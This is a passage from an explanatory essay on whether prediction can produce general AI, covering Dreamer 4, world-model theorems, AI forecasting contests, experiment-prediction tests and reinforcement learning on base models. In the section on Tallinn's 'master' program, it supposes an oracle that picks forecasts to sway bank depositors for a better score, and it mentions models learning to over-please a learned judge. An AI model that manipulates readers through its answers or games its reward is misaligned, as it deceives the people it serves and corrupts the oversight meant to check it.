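3. The agent practised inside the world model by reinforcement learning. It never touched the real game during training.

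They then let it play 1,000 hour-long games. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of them and an iron pickaxe in 29%, and found a diamond in 0.7%. An agent built on Gemma 3, a Google language model that also processes images, only imitated the players and made an iron pickaxe in 11% of games. Practice helped the first agent most with the hardest steps and also made it faster.

This is good evidence that a learned predictor can help a system act better than the examples it started from. It also supports Karnofsky's idea of a fixed dataset, since Dreamer 4 collected no new data. With the players' actions for only 100 of the 2,541 hours of recordings, the world model gained at least 85% of the accuracy that the full set of actions provides.

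But people supplied much of the plan. During the test, the agent received a fixed sequence of prompts, each naming the next task to attempt on the way to a diamond. The predictions were also far from perfect. The world model could take account of only the last 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes changed by themselves. Even so, a person playing inside it completed 14 of 16 tasks, compared with 5 in the best earlier model. The results don't show how many of the agent's failures came from bad predictions and how many from bad planning.

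Hafner and colleagues also had to guard against errors that come from learning by watching. They trained the world model on an unselected sample of play, because a model trained only on successful games would predict success too often. They also prevented its predictions from depending on the agent's current task, since looking for a diamond doesn't affect whether a rock contains one. Finally, they penalised the agent for straying too far from what the players had done, which gives it fewer opportunities to exploit mistakes in the world model.

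### What a capable agent must know

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) addresses the reverse question of whether an agent that can reach many different goals must have a world model, and proves that it must. The proof assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can always see which state it is in and can get from any state to any other, and that the probabilities of each action's outcomes never change.

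The agent accepts goals with several steps, such as reaching the kitchen and then pressing a switch. The depth *n* is the largest number of steps it can handle. The failure rate δ measures how far it falls short of the best possible agent. If δ is 0.1, its chance of achieving any such goal is at least 90% of the best agent's chance. Let P be the probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. Anyone who can give the agent goals and see how it responds can then estimate P, with a limited error:

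error ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a probability of 0.5, a depth of 101 and a failure rate of 0.1, the limit is √(0.5 / 90), or about 0.07. A failure rate of 0.9 raises the limit to 0.22, but at a depth of 10,001 even that agent's behaviour is enough to estimate the probability to within about 0.02.

The proof works by making the agent bet. Suppose a robot keeps pushing a sticky door that opens half of the time. It can choose between two goals: press a left-hand button and then have the door open on at most 30 of the next 100 pushes, or press a right-hand button and then have it open on more than 30. A competent robot presses the right-hand button, because more than 30 openings is far more likely. If the threshold is raised step by step, the robot will switch to the left-hand button at around 50, and this switching point reveals the probability that the door opens.

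Agents that pursue only one-step goals are an exception. An agent that has one try at opening a door can choose well by knowing that pushing works better than pulling, without knowing how often either one works. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent's choices may reveal nothing about the probabilities. Capable agents can also have a poor idea of how likely rare events are. For a probability of 0.001, with the same depth of 101 and failure rate of 0.1, the permitted error is almost 0.005, nearly five times the probability itself.

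They also tested the idea on agents in a small simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem did not strictly apply to them. The estimates still became more accurate as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random, if their failure rate is below one half. For the numbers above, the limit rises from 0.07 to about 0.12. A further result covers agents that can't see which state they are in. Cifuentes calls this result somewhat counterintuitive, because the best way to achieve the goals in the proof is to move mostly at random, and the agent might succeed without noticing. The result might no longer hold if the agent also had to achieve the goals quickly.

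These theorems imply that prediction is necessary for any agent that can pursue a wide range of long goals. Kim and Lee's AIQI predicts only its own total reward, but it is not a counterexample because it pursues a single reward and has to learn again when that reward changes.

The theorems do not show that prediction is sufficient for general intelligence. Richens and colleagues write that an accurate world model can be used to work out a good policy for any well-defined goal, without new data. This is true of the Rubik's Cube, whose rules determine the shortest solution to every position, but finding those solutions still takes a search. The theorem also shows only that an agent's behaviour contains the information in a world model, not that the agent uses this information to plan.

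### Tallinn's "master" program

Tallinn thought that very little separated a predictor from an agent. In the emails, he described a trivial "master" program that queries the oracle for the best action, carries it out and repeats. In his example, the goal is to minimise the oxygen in the atmosphere, and the actions are sending packets of data over the internet. The program could also query the oracle for improvements to the oracle's code and install them.

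Karnofsky replied on 26 May that this would probably work. But a program that can only send data might achieve less than an able-bodied person with plenty of money. This objection is weak because people can do a great deal by sending messages, including hiring others.

A better objection is that the master program is trivial only if the oracle can already plan. A full-sized internet packet typically holds 1,500 bytes, so there are about 10^3,600 possible packets. A master program connected to the two-line program would have to query it about each packet in turn, and would never finish and send one. If the master program is instead connected to a system that can propose good packets, it needs only a few lines of code, much like the loops that programmers later put around language models. AIXI's formula has the same structure, with the maximisation written out in full.

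One of the 2011 commenters argued that no master program is needed, because the oracle is already an agent. To choose an answer, it would predict the consequences of giving each possible answer and give the one with the best consequences. Tallinn had similarly written on 17 May that an oracle might have the implicit goal of making its answers true.

Suppose people ask such an oracle whether a bank will fail. If it announces a 1% chance, depositors stay calm and the chance is 1%. If it announces 50%, enough depositors withdraw their money to make the chance 50%. Both forecasts are correct, but the first has an average log loss of 0.06 and the second 0.69. An oracle that chose its answers to minimize this loss would announce 1%, influencing depositors' behavior to get a better score.

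The two-line program makes only one prediction, about an action the user has named. Its dataset is fixed, so it gets no data on what happened after it printed an answer. Karnofsky also pointed out that people routinely estimate the consequences of an action without carrying it out.

The planning loop is closer to the commenter's description, since it does choose among actions by their consequences. But it scores what would happen if the user took each action, and does not account for what the user will do after reading the report. If the best treatment is so unpleasant that most patients abandon it, the loop will recommend it anyway. A version that also predicted the patient's reaction might report a milder treatment that the patient would finish. That version would be more useful, but it would choose what to print for the effect on the reader, as the commenter said an oracle would.

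## How well AI systems predict, compared with people

Karnofsky's argument starts from a prediction function as good as the human one. By late 2026, AI systems predicted world events a few months ahead about as well as the best human forecasters. They also predicted the results of some kinds of experiment at least as well as specialists. The systems are mostly language models with extra training and software for searching the news, so they do more than predict. These tests score only their predictions.

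### The Brier score

Forecasters often use the Brier score instead of log loss. For a yes-or-no question, it is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome:

Brier score = (p − o)²

*p* is the probability the forecaster gave the event, and *o* is 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives rain a probability of 0.8 scores 0.04 if it rains and 0.64 if it doesn't. If it rains on 80% of days, a forecaster who always says 0.8 averages 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64, or 0.16, while one who always says 0.5 averages 0.25.

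If 80% of the events in a test happen, a forecaster who always says 0.99 gets an average Brier score of about 0.20, which is better than the 0.25 for one who always says 0.5. Under log loss, the first forecaster does worse, scoring 0.93 against 0.69. Both rules are strictly proper, but the Brier penalty for a confident mistake is at most 1, while the log loss penalty has no upper limit.

### Forecasting world events

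The forecasting website Metaculus runs regular contests between AI bots and professional forecasters, whom it calls Pros. In spring 2026, 173 bots answered 297 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten Pros answered 99 of the same questions. Metaculus combined the forecasts of ten leading bots, chosen by their results on the other questions, and compared them with the Pros' combined forecasts.

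The score is essentially 100 times the difference between the two teams' average log loss. A score of −20 means that the bots typically assigned about 18% less probability than the Pros did to the outcome that occurred, and a score of −0.26 means about 0.3% less. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) lists the scores for every season in which Pros took part.

| Season | Bots' score against the Pros | Statistically clear win for the Pros? |
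|---|---|---|
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |

If the teams were equally good, a gap at least as large as the one in summer 2026 would occur by chance about 94% of the time. The Pros still did better as individuals. Four of the ten beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring.

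According to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, AI systems also took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup, an open contest with hundreds of entrants that ended in September 2026. It was the first time an AI had won. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), the forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote that he thought the best language models were now close to competing with the best people on social and political questions. A year earlier, he had written that they couldn't compete. De Neufville works with Preseen, a company that makes AI forecasters.

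ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier tournaments. Half of its questions come from data such as share prices and economic statistics. The other half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and are often about one-off events. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. One of them, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters on the market questions, which no AI had done before.

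This was slightly earlier than expected. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* had given Brier scores of 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5, and 0.081 for superforecasters. Models were improving by about 0.016 a year, and at that rate they would catch up in late 2026. They had already passed the median member of the public. Karnofsky's second premise requires only predictions as good as people's, so on questions of this kind, AI met the standard set by ordinary people well before it caught up with the experts.

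Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters on ForecastBench made their predictions in 2024, while the AI systems keep improving. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but the institute also acknowledges the problem. Its comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for question difficulty that becomes less reliable with time, and it planned to collect new human forecasts in the fall of 2026. The Metaculus contests don't have this weakness, because the bots and Pros answer the same questions in the same season, and the two groups finished almost level there too.

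### Leaked answers and market prices

A prediction test is invalid if the answer is in the system's training data or in something it can look up. Tournaments largely avoid this problem by asking about events that haven't happened yet. Tests on past events are riskier because a search for old news can return an article written after the event.

A system can also do well by copying other people's forecasts. Metaculus hides the Pros' forecasts from the bots, but ForecastBench includes a market price in each market question. A price of 36 cents for a contract that pays a dollar if an event happens is roughly a forecast of 36%. The prices are taken ten days before forecasts are due, and the superforecasters saw them too.

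In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous Dominus (2026) calculated how well someone would score by submitting that price. ForecastBench converts difficulty-adjusted Brier scores into an index on which always saying 50% scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100. In August 2026, copying the price would have scored about 70.9, compared with 75.6 for the superforecasters and 76.6 for Cassi. The benchmark's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, so even with the price they did worse than if they had submitted it unchanged.

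Dominus also compared 527 sets of forecasts with the market and found that 442 were significantly worse. None was demonstrably better after a correction for the number of comparisons, although Cassi and the superforecasters came closest. The comparison was slightly unfair to the forecasters, because it used the market price on the day forecasts were due, which was more accurate than the older price they had all seen. Still, results on market questions mostly measure what a forecaster can add to a crowd's estimate, so they are weaker evidence that AI could match people without starting from such an estimate.

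### Predicting experiments

Forecasting an experiment is the closest match to the 2011 program. The description of the set-up corresponds to the program's data, and the treatment corresponds to its hypothetical action. The researchers also impose the treatment themselves, which usually avoids confounding.

The newest tests are about AI research. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026), Bansal, Pareja and colleagues had three AI models propose 288 changes to programs for eight machine-learning tasks, then make the changes and measure the results. One change added a second model and averaged its predictions with the first one's, which reduced the log loss from 0.432 to 0.361. Five AI models then predicted the new score from the task, the old code and its score, and the proposed change.

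The best AI system, Claude Opus 5.5, correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall for 82% of the changes. Its predictions accounted for 49% of the variation in the results overall, but this ranged from 39% for identifying dog breeds to 94% for detecting toxic comments. Under a simple statistical model, always choosing the change Claude ranked highest would achieve roughly 70% of the gain from choosing the best one.

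The test had no human baseline. It may also have been easier than real research, because the models had been told to worsen the score with half of the changes, and deliberately harmful changes may be easier to recognise.

Bansal and colleagues' figures imply that Opus 5.5 slightly overestimated how much changes would matter, since the results were on average about 80% as large as it had predicted. The paper concludes that all five models underestimate this, but it starts from the results and looks back at the predictions. When the score rose by 2 units, for example, Opus 5.5 had predicted a rise of about 1.2. Good forecasters should also fall short in such cases, because they can't tell in advance which ideas will do exceptionally well.

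AI systems predict better with relevant experience. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) used more than 2,600 records of experiments on language models. Knowledge from earlier experiments in the same setting raised the correlation between the predicted and actual rankings of new experiments by 0.27. When models used this knowledge to decide which experiments to run, the best improvement they found was 15.8% larger. Adding such knowledge could help more than switching to another model or having the model reason for longer, which supports Karnofsky's emphasis on data.

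A year earlier, *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) had tested whether models could predict which of two research ideas would work better. OpenAI's o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than guessing, even when they could look up related papers. The tests are too different to measure progress exactly, but within that year, systems without special training had clearly become useful for this task.

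Laboratory science is harder to predict. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 405 questions from physics, chemistry and biology papers published after March 2025, with web search turned off so that the models couldn't find the papers. Some questions had three or four possible answers, while others required an explanation or a number. The models got between 14% and 26% right, and specialists in the same subfields got about 20%. The best models tested, such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, were several versions behind those available by the end of 2026.

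The larger difference was that the specialists knew which of their answers to trust. They were right about 5% of the time when they thought that nobody could predict the result without running the experiment, and about 80% of the time when they thought it was very predictable. The models' accuracy was about 20% regardless of how predictable they rated the result. They were more accurate on questions that the specialists considered predictable, but their own ratings didn't reflect this. A laboratory could therefore use the specialists' ratings, but not the models', to decide which experiments to skip.

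AI did much better in an earlier neuroscience test, BrainBench. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) gave language models and 171 neuroscientists two versions of a paper's abstract, one real and one with the results changed. On average, the models picked the real version 81.4% of the time and the neuroscientists 63.4%. Even the neuroscientists who rated their own expertise on a question highest reached 66.2%. A model was counted as picking the version with the lower average log loss per token.

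Luo and colleagues found no sign that the models had memorised the abstracts. The models also did much worse when they were given only the sentences with the results, so they must have been using the background and methods, not just relying on clumsy changes in the wording.

The main difference between the two tests is that BrainBench supplies the right answer alongside a wrong one, so guessing gets 50%, whereas many SciPredict questions require producing the answer. The models were also right more often on BrainBench when they were more confident. But Luo and colleagues measured confidence by the difference in log loss between the two versions, while Sehwag and colleagues asked the models to rate their own answers. A model's probabilities may contain information about its reliability that it can't report in words.

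### Experiments on people

People's answers in social-science experiments have been easier to predict, at least on average. In *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science*, Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024) found a correlation of 0.89 between GPT-4's forecasts and the actual effects in a large study of emotions and gender. The correlation was 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 experts and 0.07 for the older GPT-3.5.

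A larger study in *Nature*, led by the psychologist Ashwini Ashokkumar, had GPT-4 answer as the participants in 70 American survey experiments. The researchers gave GPT-4 a description of each imaginary participant, including traits such as age, education and politics. If support for a policy was 6 points higher among imaginary participants who read a message than among those who didn't, the predicted effect of the message was 6 points. GPT-4's predictions were about as accurate as people's pooled forecasts.

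taz's *KI in der Sozialwissenschaft* reports that it overestimated the effects about twofold, as human forecasters also tend to do. A correlation doesn't reveal this, because someone who doubles every effect still gets a correlation of 1. GPT-4 was also much less accurate on 15 large studies that included field experiments. What people would say in a survey is apparently easier to predict than what they do.

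Individuals are harder to predict than averages. *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction of human social media* cites a project that interviewed 1,052 people for two hours each and built an AI agent to imitate each of them. The agents reproduced people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later. If people repeated 80% of their own answers, the agents would match 68%. But *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) reports on a newer study in which such "digital twins" did not yet replicate the views of the people they imitated. Karnofsky suggested in 2011 that predicting individuals precisely might be impossible, and the retest shows that people can't fully predict themselves either.

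### Centaur

Marcel Binz and colleagues described Centaur, a model of individual behaviour, in *Nature* in 2025. They wrote out 160 psychology experiments as text, including what each participant saw and chose, then trained Meta's language model Llama to predict each choice from the text before it. The experiments covered memory, gambling, learning and many other subjects, with more than 60,000 participants and 10 million choices.

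On participants left out of the training, Centaur had an average log loss of 0.44, compared with 0.56 for the models that psychologists had built for particular tasks. This means that Centaur typically assigned a probability of about 64% to the choice a person made, while the specialised models assigned about 57%. Centaur predicted more accurately than those models in almost every experiment.

Binz and colleagues also replaced the spaceships in one game with flying carpets, added a third option to a two-option game, and tried logic problems unlike anything in the training data. Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the original Llama did, so some of what it had learned carried over to other tasks.

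Centaur's critics argue that it imitates choices without modelling how people think. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that it could recall up to 256 digits in a memory test, while people usually manage about seven. They also got it to give reaction times of a thousandth of a second, which no person could achieve. Researchers at Zhejiang University removed or falsified the instructions for some tasks, and Centaur often still predicted people's original choices better than the specialised models did. It was presumably relying on patterns in the earlier choices, such as whether someone tends to repeat an option that has just paid off.

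These results count against Centaur as a theory of the mind, but much less against it as a predictor. Someone who knows a friend's habits can predict what the friend will do without knowing how the friend's memory works. Binz and colleagues used Centaur to find choices that should have been predictable but that an existing theory got wrong, which helped them improve the theory. But the digit test was a failure of prediction too, because Centaur was wrong about what people would do in a situation that differed from its training data in a way any psychologist would have understood.

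Kolluri, Wu and colleagues took a similar approach in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, using 2.9 million responses from 210 social-science experiments. Their best model's predictions were 36% closer to the real distribution of answers in studies it wasn't trained on. This makes it less likely that a model trained on people's responses learns only patterns specific to particular tasks, but the new studies were still the same kind of experiment.

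### Predicting orbits without gravity

Keyon Vafa and colleagues tested more directly whether good predictions require a good model of the world, in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). Newton's law of gravitation gives the force between a planet and its sun:

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, *r* is the distance between them and G is a constant. If the distance doubles, the force falls to a quarter.

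1. Vafa and colleagues simulated planets in millions of solar systems that obeyed this law.
2. They trained a neural network to predict each planet's next position from its earlier ones. It became extremely accurate, even for solar systems it had not seen.
3. They gave the trained network a small number of examples of the force on a planet and trained it further to predict the force in other cases.
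4. They used a program that looks for simple formulas to find the law behind the network's answers.

The network predicted the forces badly. The formula that fitted its answers was complicated and did not resemble Newton's, and it changed when Vafa and colleagues used a different sample of solar systems. A comparison method that received the true state of each solar system did recover Newton's law. The researchers concluded that the network had learned rules of thumb that worked for predicting positions, instead of the mechanics that produced them.

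One reply is that predicting an orbit doesn't require knowing the force. Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses in 1609, and Newton didn't publish his law of gravitation until 1687. A network that continues an ellipse has learned something true about planets. Step 3 also tests how readily the network learns about forces from a few examples, and the network may do badly even if it contains some of the necessary information.

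In another reply, *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), Ziming Liu and colleagues argue that the result depends on how the network is trained. When they had it predict positions as continuous numbers instead of tokens and added noise during training, it learned to fit ellipses. When they also limited it to the last few positions, so that it could no longer fit a curve to a long stretch of the orbit, it developed an internal representation of gravitational force. Learning to predict can therefore lead to Newton's law, but the researchers had to know which restriction would help.

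Both kinds of network could predict every observed orbit perfectly and still give different answers to a user who asks about a hypothetical action. If the sun suddenly lost half its mass, for example, Newton's law implies that a planet on a circular orbit would be moving just fast enough to escape. A network that only continues ellipses would predict that the planet stays in orbit.

### Questions that the tests leave out

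The 2011 program has to predict what would happen if its user did something, while questions in forecasting tournaments are mostly about what will happen. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts there expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still behind the top superforecasters on conditional questions in 2026.

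Even a good conditional forecast may not show what an action causes. The institute is therefore testing AI systems on Freeciv, a strategy game. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see how the outcome differs, which they can't do with an election. Forecasts for the distant future are also hard to test, because researchers might have to wait 50 years for the result.

Fast change also makes forecasting difficult. In the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and it solved one in September. A single miss proves little, since events with a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty, but Astral Codex Ten notes that forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. They usually start from how often something has happened before, which may work badly when the world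 is changing in a new way.

A system that overcame all these problems would satisfy the second premise, that its predictions are at least as good as people's in every domain. This would not settle the third premise, because in all these tests the system is given its questions. In the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, for example, AI models had to generate the 288 changes before any model could predict their effects.

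## What language models gained from training beyond prediction

AI systems could propose those 288 changes because their training went beyond prediction. Language models are the largest attempt so far to build ability from prediction. Developers first train them to predict text, then to reach goals such as solving a maths problem or passing a software test. How far their success supports Karnofsky depends on how much of their ability they already had after the first stage.

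### From predicting text to earning rewards

In the first stage, the model reads an enormous amount of text, gives a probability to every possible next token, and adjusts its parameters to reduce its log loss. The result is a base model. Since it gives each token a probability in view of all the earlier ones, it also gives a probability to any whole text:

p(text) = p(token 1) × p(token 2 | token 1) × p(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2) × …

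If three tokens get probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, the text they form has a probability of 0.09.

The second stage is instruction tuning. People write requests and good answers to them, and the model learns to predict the answers, again by reducing log loss. After this training, the model usually answers a question such as "What is the capital of Peru?", whereas a base model may continue with another quiz question because lists of questions are common online.

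The third stage is reinforcement learning. At first this relied on people's preferences. People compared pairs of answers, a second model learned to predict which answer they would prefer, and its predictions served as the reward. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that for many reasoning tasks a program can check the result instead, and gives this as one reason why reinforcement learning became central to "reasoning" models such as OpenAI's o1 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1. A common version works like this:

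1. The model writes several solutions to the same problem.
2. A program gives each solution a reward of 1 if the answer is right (or the code passes its tests) and 0 if not.
3. Training compares each reward with the average for the group.
4. It makes the tokens in above-average solutions more probable, and the tokens in below-average ones less probable.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, give the formula for the third step. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, it is:

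advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If two of eight solutions are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43. Each right solution gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends using rewards that a program can check wherever possible. A program gives the same score every time and uses almost no compute, while a learned judge only approximates quality, and the model can learn to produce answers that the judge scores too highly. For most open-ended questions, however, no program can check whether an answer is helpful.

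### When the output stops being a prediction

A base model used to write text is acting as a policy, since its probabilities determine which token comes next. But those probabilities still describe something outside the model. Before instruction tuning, they describe how similar texts usually continue, and afterward they describe how the people who wrote the tuning examples would answer.

From the first update of reinforcement learning, a language model's probabilities are part of a policy and no longer predictions of text. Suppose that 70% of people who write about a certain puzzle give the wrong answer, 12, and 30% give the right one, 15. A perfect base model gives 15 a probability of 0.3, because any other number would increase its expected log loss. If a program then checks the model's answers and rewards only 15, training pushes the probability of 15 towards 1. A probability near 1 would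 be a bad forecast of what people write, but it now measures how likely the model is to answer 15.

The model can still make predictions, but in words. If someone asks what share of people get the puzzle wrong, a good model answers "about 70%", and the probability it gives to the token "70" is again part of its policy. Log loss on ordinary text is therefore no longer a good measure of such a model. This fits the earlier finding that GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss but very different scores on a capabilities index.

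### What base models could do alone

GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020, had 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as GPT-2. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern describes how it did arithmetic, translated, unscrambled anagrams and solved analogies from college entrance tests when given a few examples in its prompt. Given "sea: mer, house: maison, dog:", for example, GPT-3 would continue with "chien". Its parameters did not change during this, and nobody had trained it separately on translation.

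Gwern's explanation is that the internet contains too many small tasks for a network to memorise. A network can store tens of thousands of sums in the space it would need for a general method of addition, but it can't store every sum in its training data. With enough data, a model that can add therefore predicts better than one that has memorised sums. Similarly, a model that can infer the task from the preceding text predicts better than one that has to learn each task separately.

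This is good evidence for part of Karnofsky's view, because training on prediction alone produced abilities that nobody had designed. But users had to write the text so that the answer they wanted was its likely continuation. A request for a cure for cancer would more likely have produced something like a news article than a serious attempt at research.

Base models have become much stronger since GPT-3. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that two other open base models, from the Qwen and Nemotron families, could solve difficult problems without any examples in the prompt, although sometimes only in a small share of attempts. AliceAI's own base model was trained with a "reasoning stage", so the term "base model" now covers more than it did then.

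### The agents of 2023

AutoGPT, a free program from the spring of 2023, was an attempt to turn GPT-4 into an agent with a simple loop. The user typed in a goal. The program prompted GPT-4 for the next step, carried it out (by searching the web or saving a file, for example), added the result to the prompt and repeated the process. This design was close to Tallinn's "master" program, with a language model in place of the oracle. AutoGPT often repeated steps without making progress or strayed from the goal.

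One reason is that small errors add up. If each step succeeds 95% of the time and the agent can't repair its mistakes, it completes a 50-step task about 8% of the time. At 99% per step, it completes 61% of such tasks. GPT-4's training rewarded single replies that people liked, so it got little practice at noticing mistakes partway through a task. The text it learned from was also mostly finished work, without the failed attempts that preceded it.

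*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) cites METR's measurements showing that GPT-3.5 could complete half of the software tasks that take a person 30 seconds, and GPT-4 half of those that take four minutes. AutoGPT users were asking for much longer work, such as market research and whole businesses. The agents of 2026 run in much the same kind of loop, with better software for memory and tools, but their models have had far more training on long tasks.

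### Counting a success in many attempts

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or brings out what it had learned from prediction. Most of the evidence uses pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

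A model that succeeds in 5% of attempts on every problem has a pass@1 of 5%, but its pass@64 is 1 − 0.95^64, or about 96%. If training then makes it solve half of the problems every time and the rest never, its pass@1 rises to 50% but its pass@64 falls to 50%.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in real models. The paper compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with versions trained further by reinforcement learning on maths problems. The trained versions did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and overtook them as the number of attempts grew into the tens or hundreds. When each model had 128 attempts, the largest base model solved about 9% more of the problems on the Minerva test than its trained version. Results were similar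 for programming and questions about images, although the starting models there had already had instruction tuning or other training.

In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell. On a set of competition problems, the base model could solve almost every problem that the trained model solved. Yue and colleagues then measured how well the base model predicted the trained model's solutions to two of these problems. It gave them high probabilities, similar to those of its own most likely solutions. They concluded that the trained models' reasoning was already within the base models' range.

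A high pass@256 can also come from luck. Answers in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which many of these studies use, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind the base model's rarest successes on the 2024 contest. For five of the six problems they could judge, at least one solution was sound. The programming results are better evidence because guessing is very unlikely to produce a program that passes every test.

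Yue and colleagues admit that random tokens would eventually spell out a correct proof given an astronomically large number of attempts, but nobody would say that a random generator can do mathematics. A base model's success within 128 attempts is much more meaningful, but someone has to recognise the right answer among 127 others to benefit from it.

### Getting the answers out without training

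In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) examined how well a base model could perform if only the method of sampling its outputs changed. They tried to sample each whole text in proportion to its probability raised to the fourth power, which favours texts to which the model already gives a high probability.

This differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens one token at a time. Suppose a model can start a solution with step A or step B. A leads to one solution with a probability of 0.4, and B leads to three solutions with a probability of 0.2 each. With a power of 4, lowering the temperature gives A a weight of 0.4⁴ and B a weight of 0.6⁴, so the model picks A 16% of the time. Karan and Du's method applies the power to each complete solution, which gives A a weight of 0.4⁴ and B a weight of three times 0.2⁴. The model then picks A 84% of the time, because A leads to the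 most probable complete solution.

No computer can check every possible text, so the method approximates this. The model writes a draft, returns to a random point and rewrites everything after it. The method then keeps either the new version or the old one, with odds that depend mostly on how probable each is under the base model. No program checks the answers, but in the maths experiments the method needs almost nine times as many tokens as ordinary text generation.

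| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Maths (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Lower temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Karan and Du's sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| Reinforcement learning on maths | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

The base model already had most of this ability, and lowering the temperature alone brought out much of it. The comparison on programming is less fair because the additional training covered only maths.

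A year later, *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reported weaker results from the same sampling. On 60 harder problems from AIME, tested with two Qwen3 models, it did no better overall than always picking the most probable token. On MATH-500, across three models, it recovered only 18% to 27% of the gain from reinforcement learning. These figures are lower partly because the paper measured gains from base models whose temperature had already been lowered.

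They then examined which tokens accounted for the gain. On 120 AIME problems, reinforcement learning had raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, from 10.0% to 19.3%. They had the base model write each solution, but used the trained model's choice wherever the two models preferred different next tokens. This replaced about 4% of the tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain. Only making the base model start with the word "Alright", as the trained model usually does, recovered 35% of the gain.

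The other choices were harder to imitate because they required the right word at the right moment. The trained model often writes "Wait" before checking a step, but when a simple rule inserted "Wait" into the base model's solutions, accuracy fell to 4.5%.

A separate, larger run also measured accuracy over many attempts:

| Qwen3-4B on 120 AIME problems | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
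| Base model | 10.3% | 31.0% | 61.6% |
| After reinforcement learning | 19.8% | 39.4% | 61.4% |
| Base model with the trained model's choices | 19.0% | 41.7% | 67.5% |

As in the earlier study, the trained model lost its lead. But with 256 attempts, the mixture solved significantly more problems than the trained model, so the trained model's choices were useful in ways that its own pass@256 did not measure. It is less certain that the mixture beats the base model, and the result doesn't prove that the base model could never have found the same solutions.

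### Problems that no attempt solves

Cai and colleagues explain why this kind of training has trouble going beyond the base model. If all eight solutions to a problem are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero. The model then learns nothing from the rewards, even though it most needs to learn from such problems.

To remedy this, they found problems near the limit of what the model could solve in 256 attempts, showed it a teacher's solutions to about 20 of them, and then continued with reinforcement learning. They did this three times with each of five models. On average, pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5.

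Yue and colleagues had found something similar with distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's solutions. Distillation raised accuracy no matter how many attempts the model was given. In both studies, models learned the new methods by training to predict better text. This supports prediction as a way of learning, but the better text has to come from someone or something that has already solved such problems.

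Other work found that models could gain new abilities without a teacher. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning does expand what a model can solve if it runs long enough. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that after learning two skills separately, a model could learn through reinforcement learning to apply one to the result of the other. For example, a model may be able to do each step of a long calculation but still have to learn how to put the steps together.

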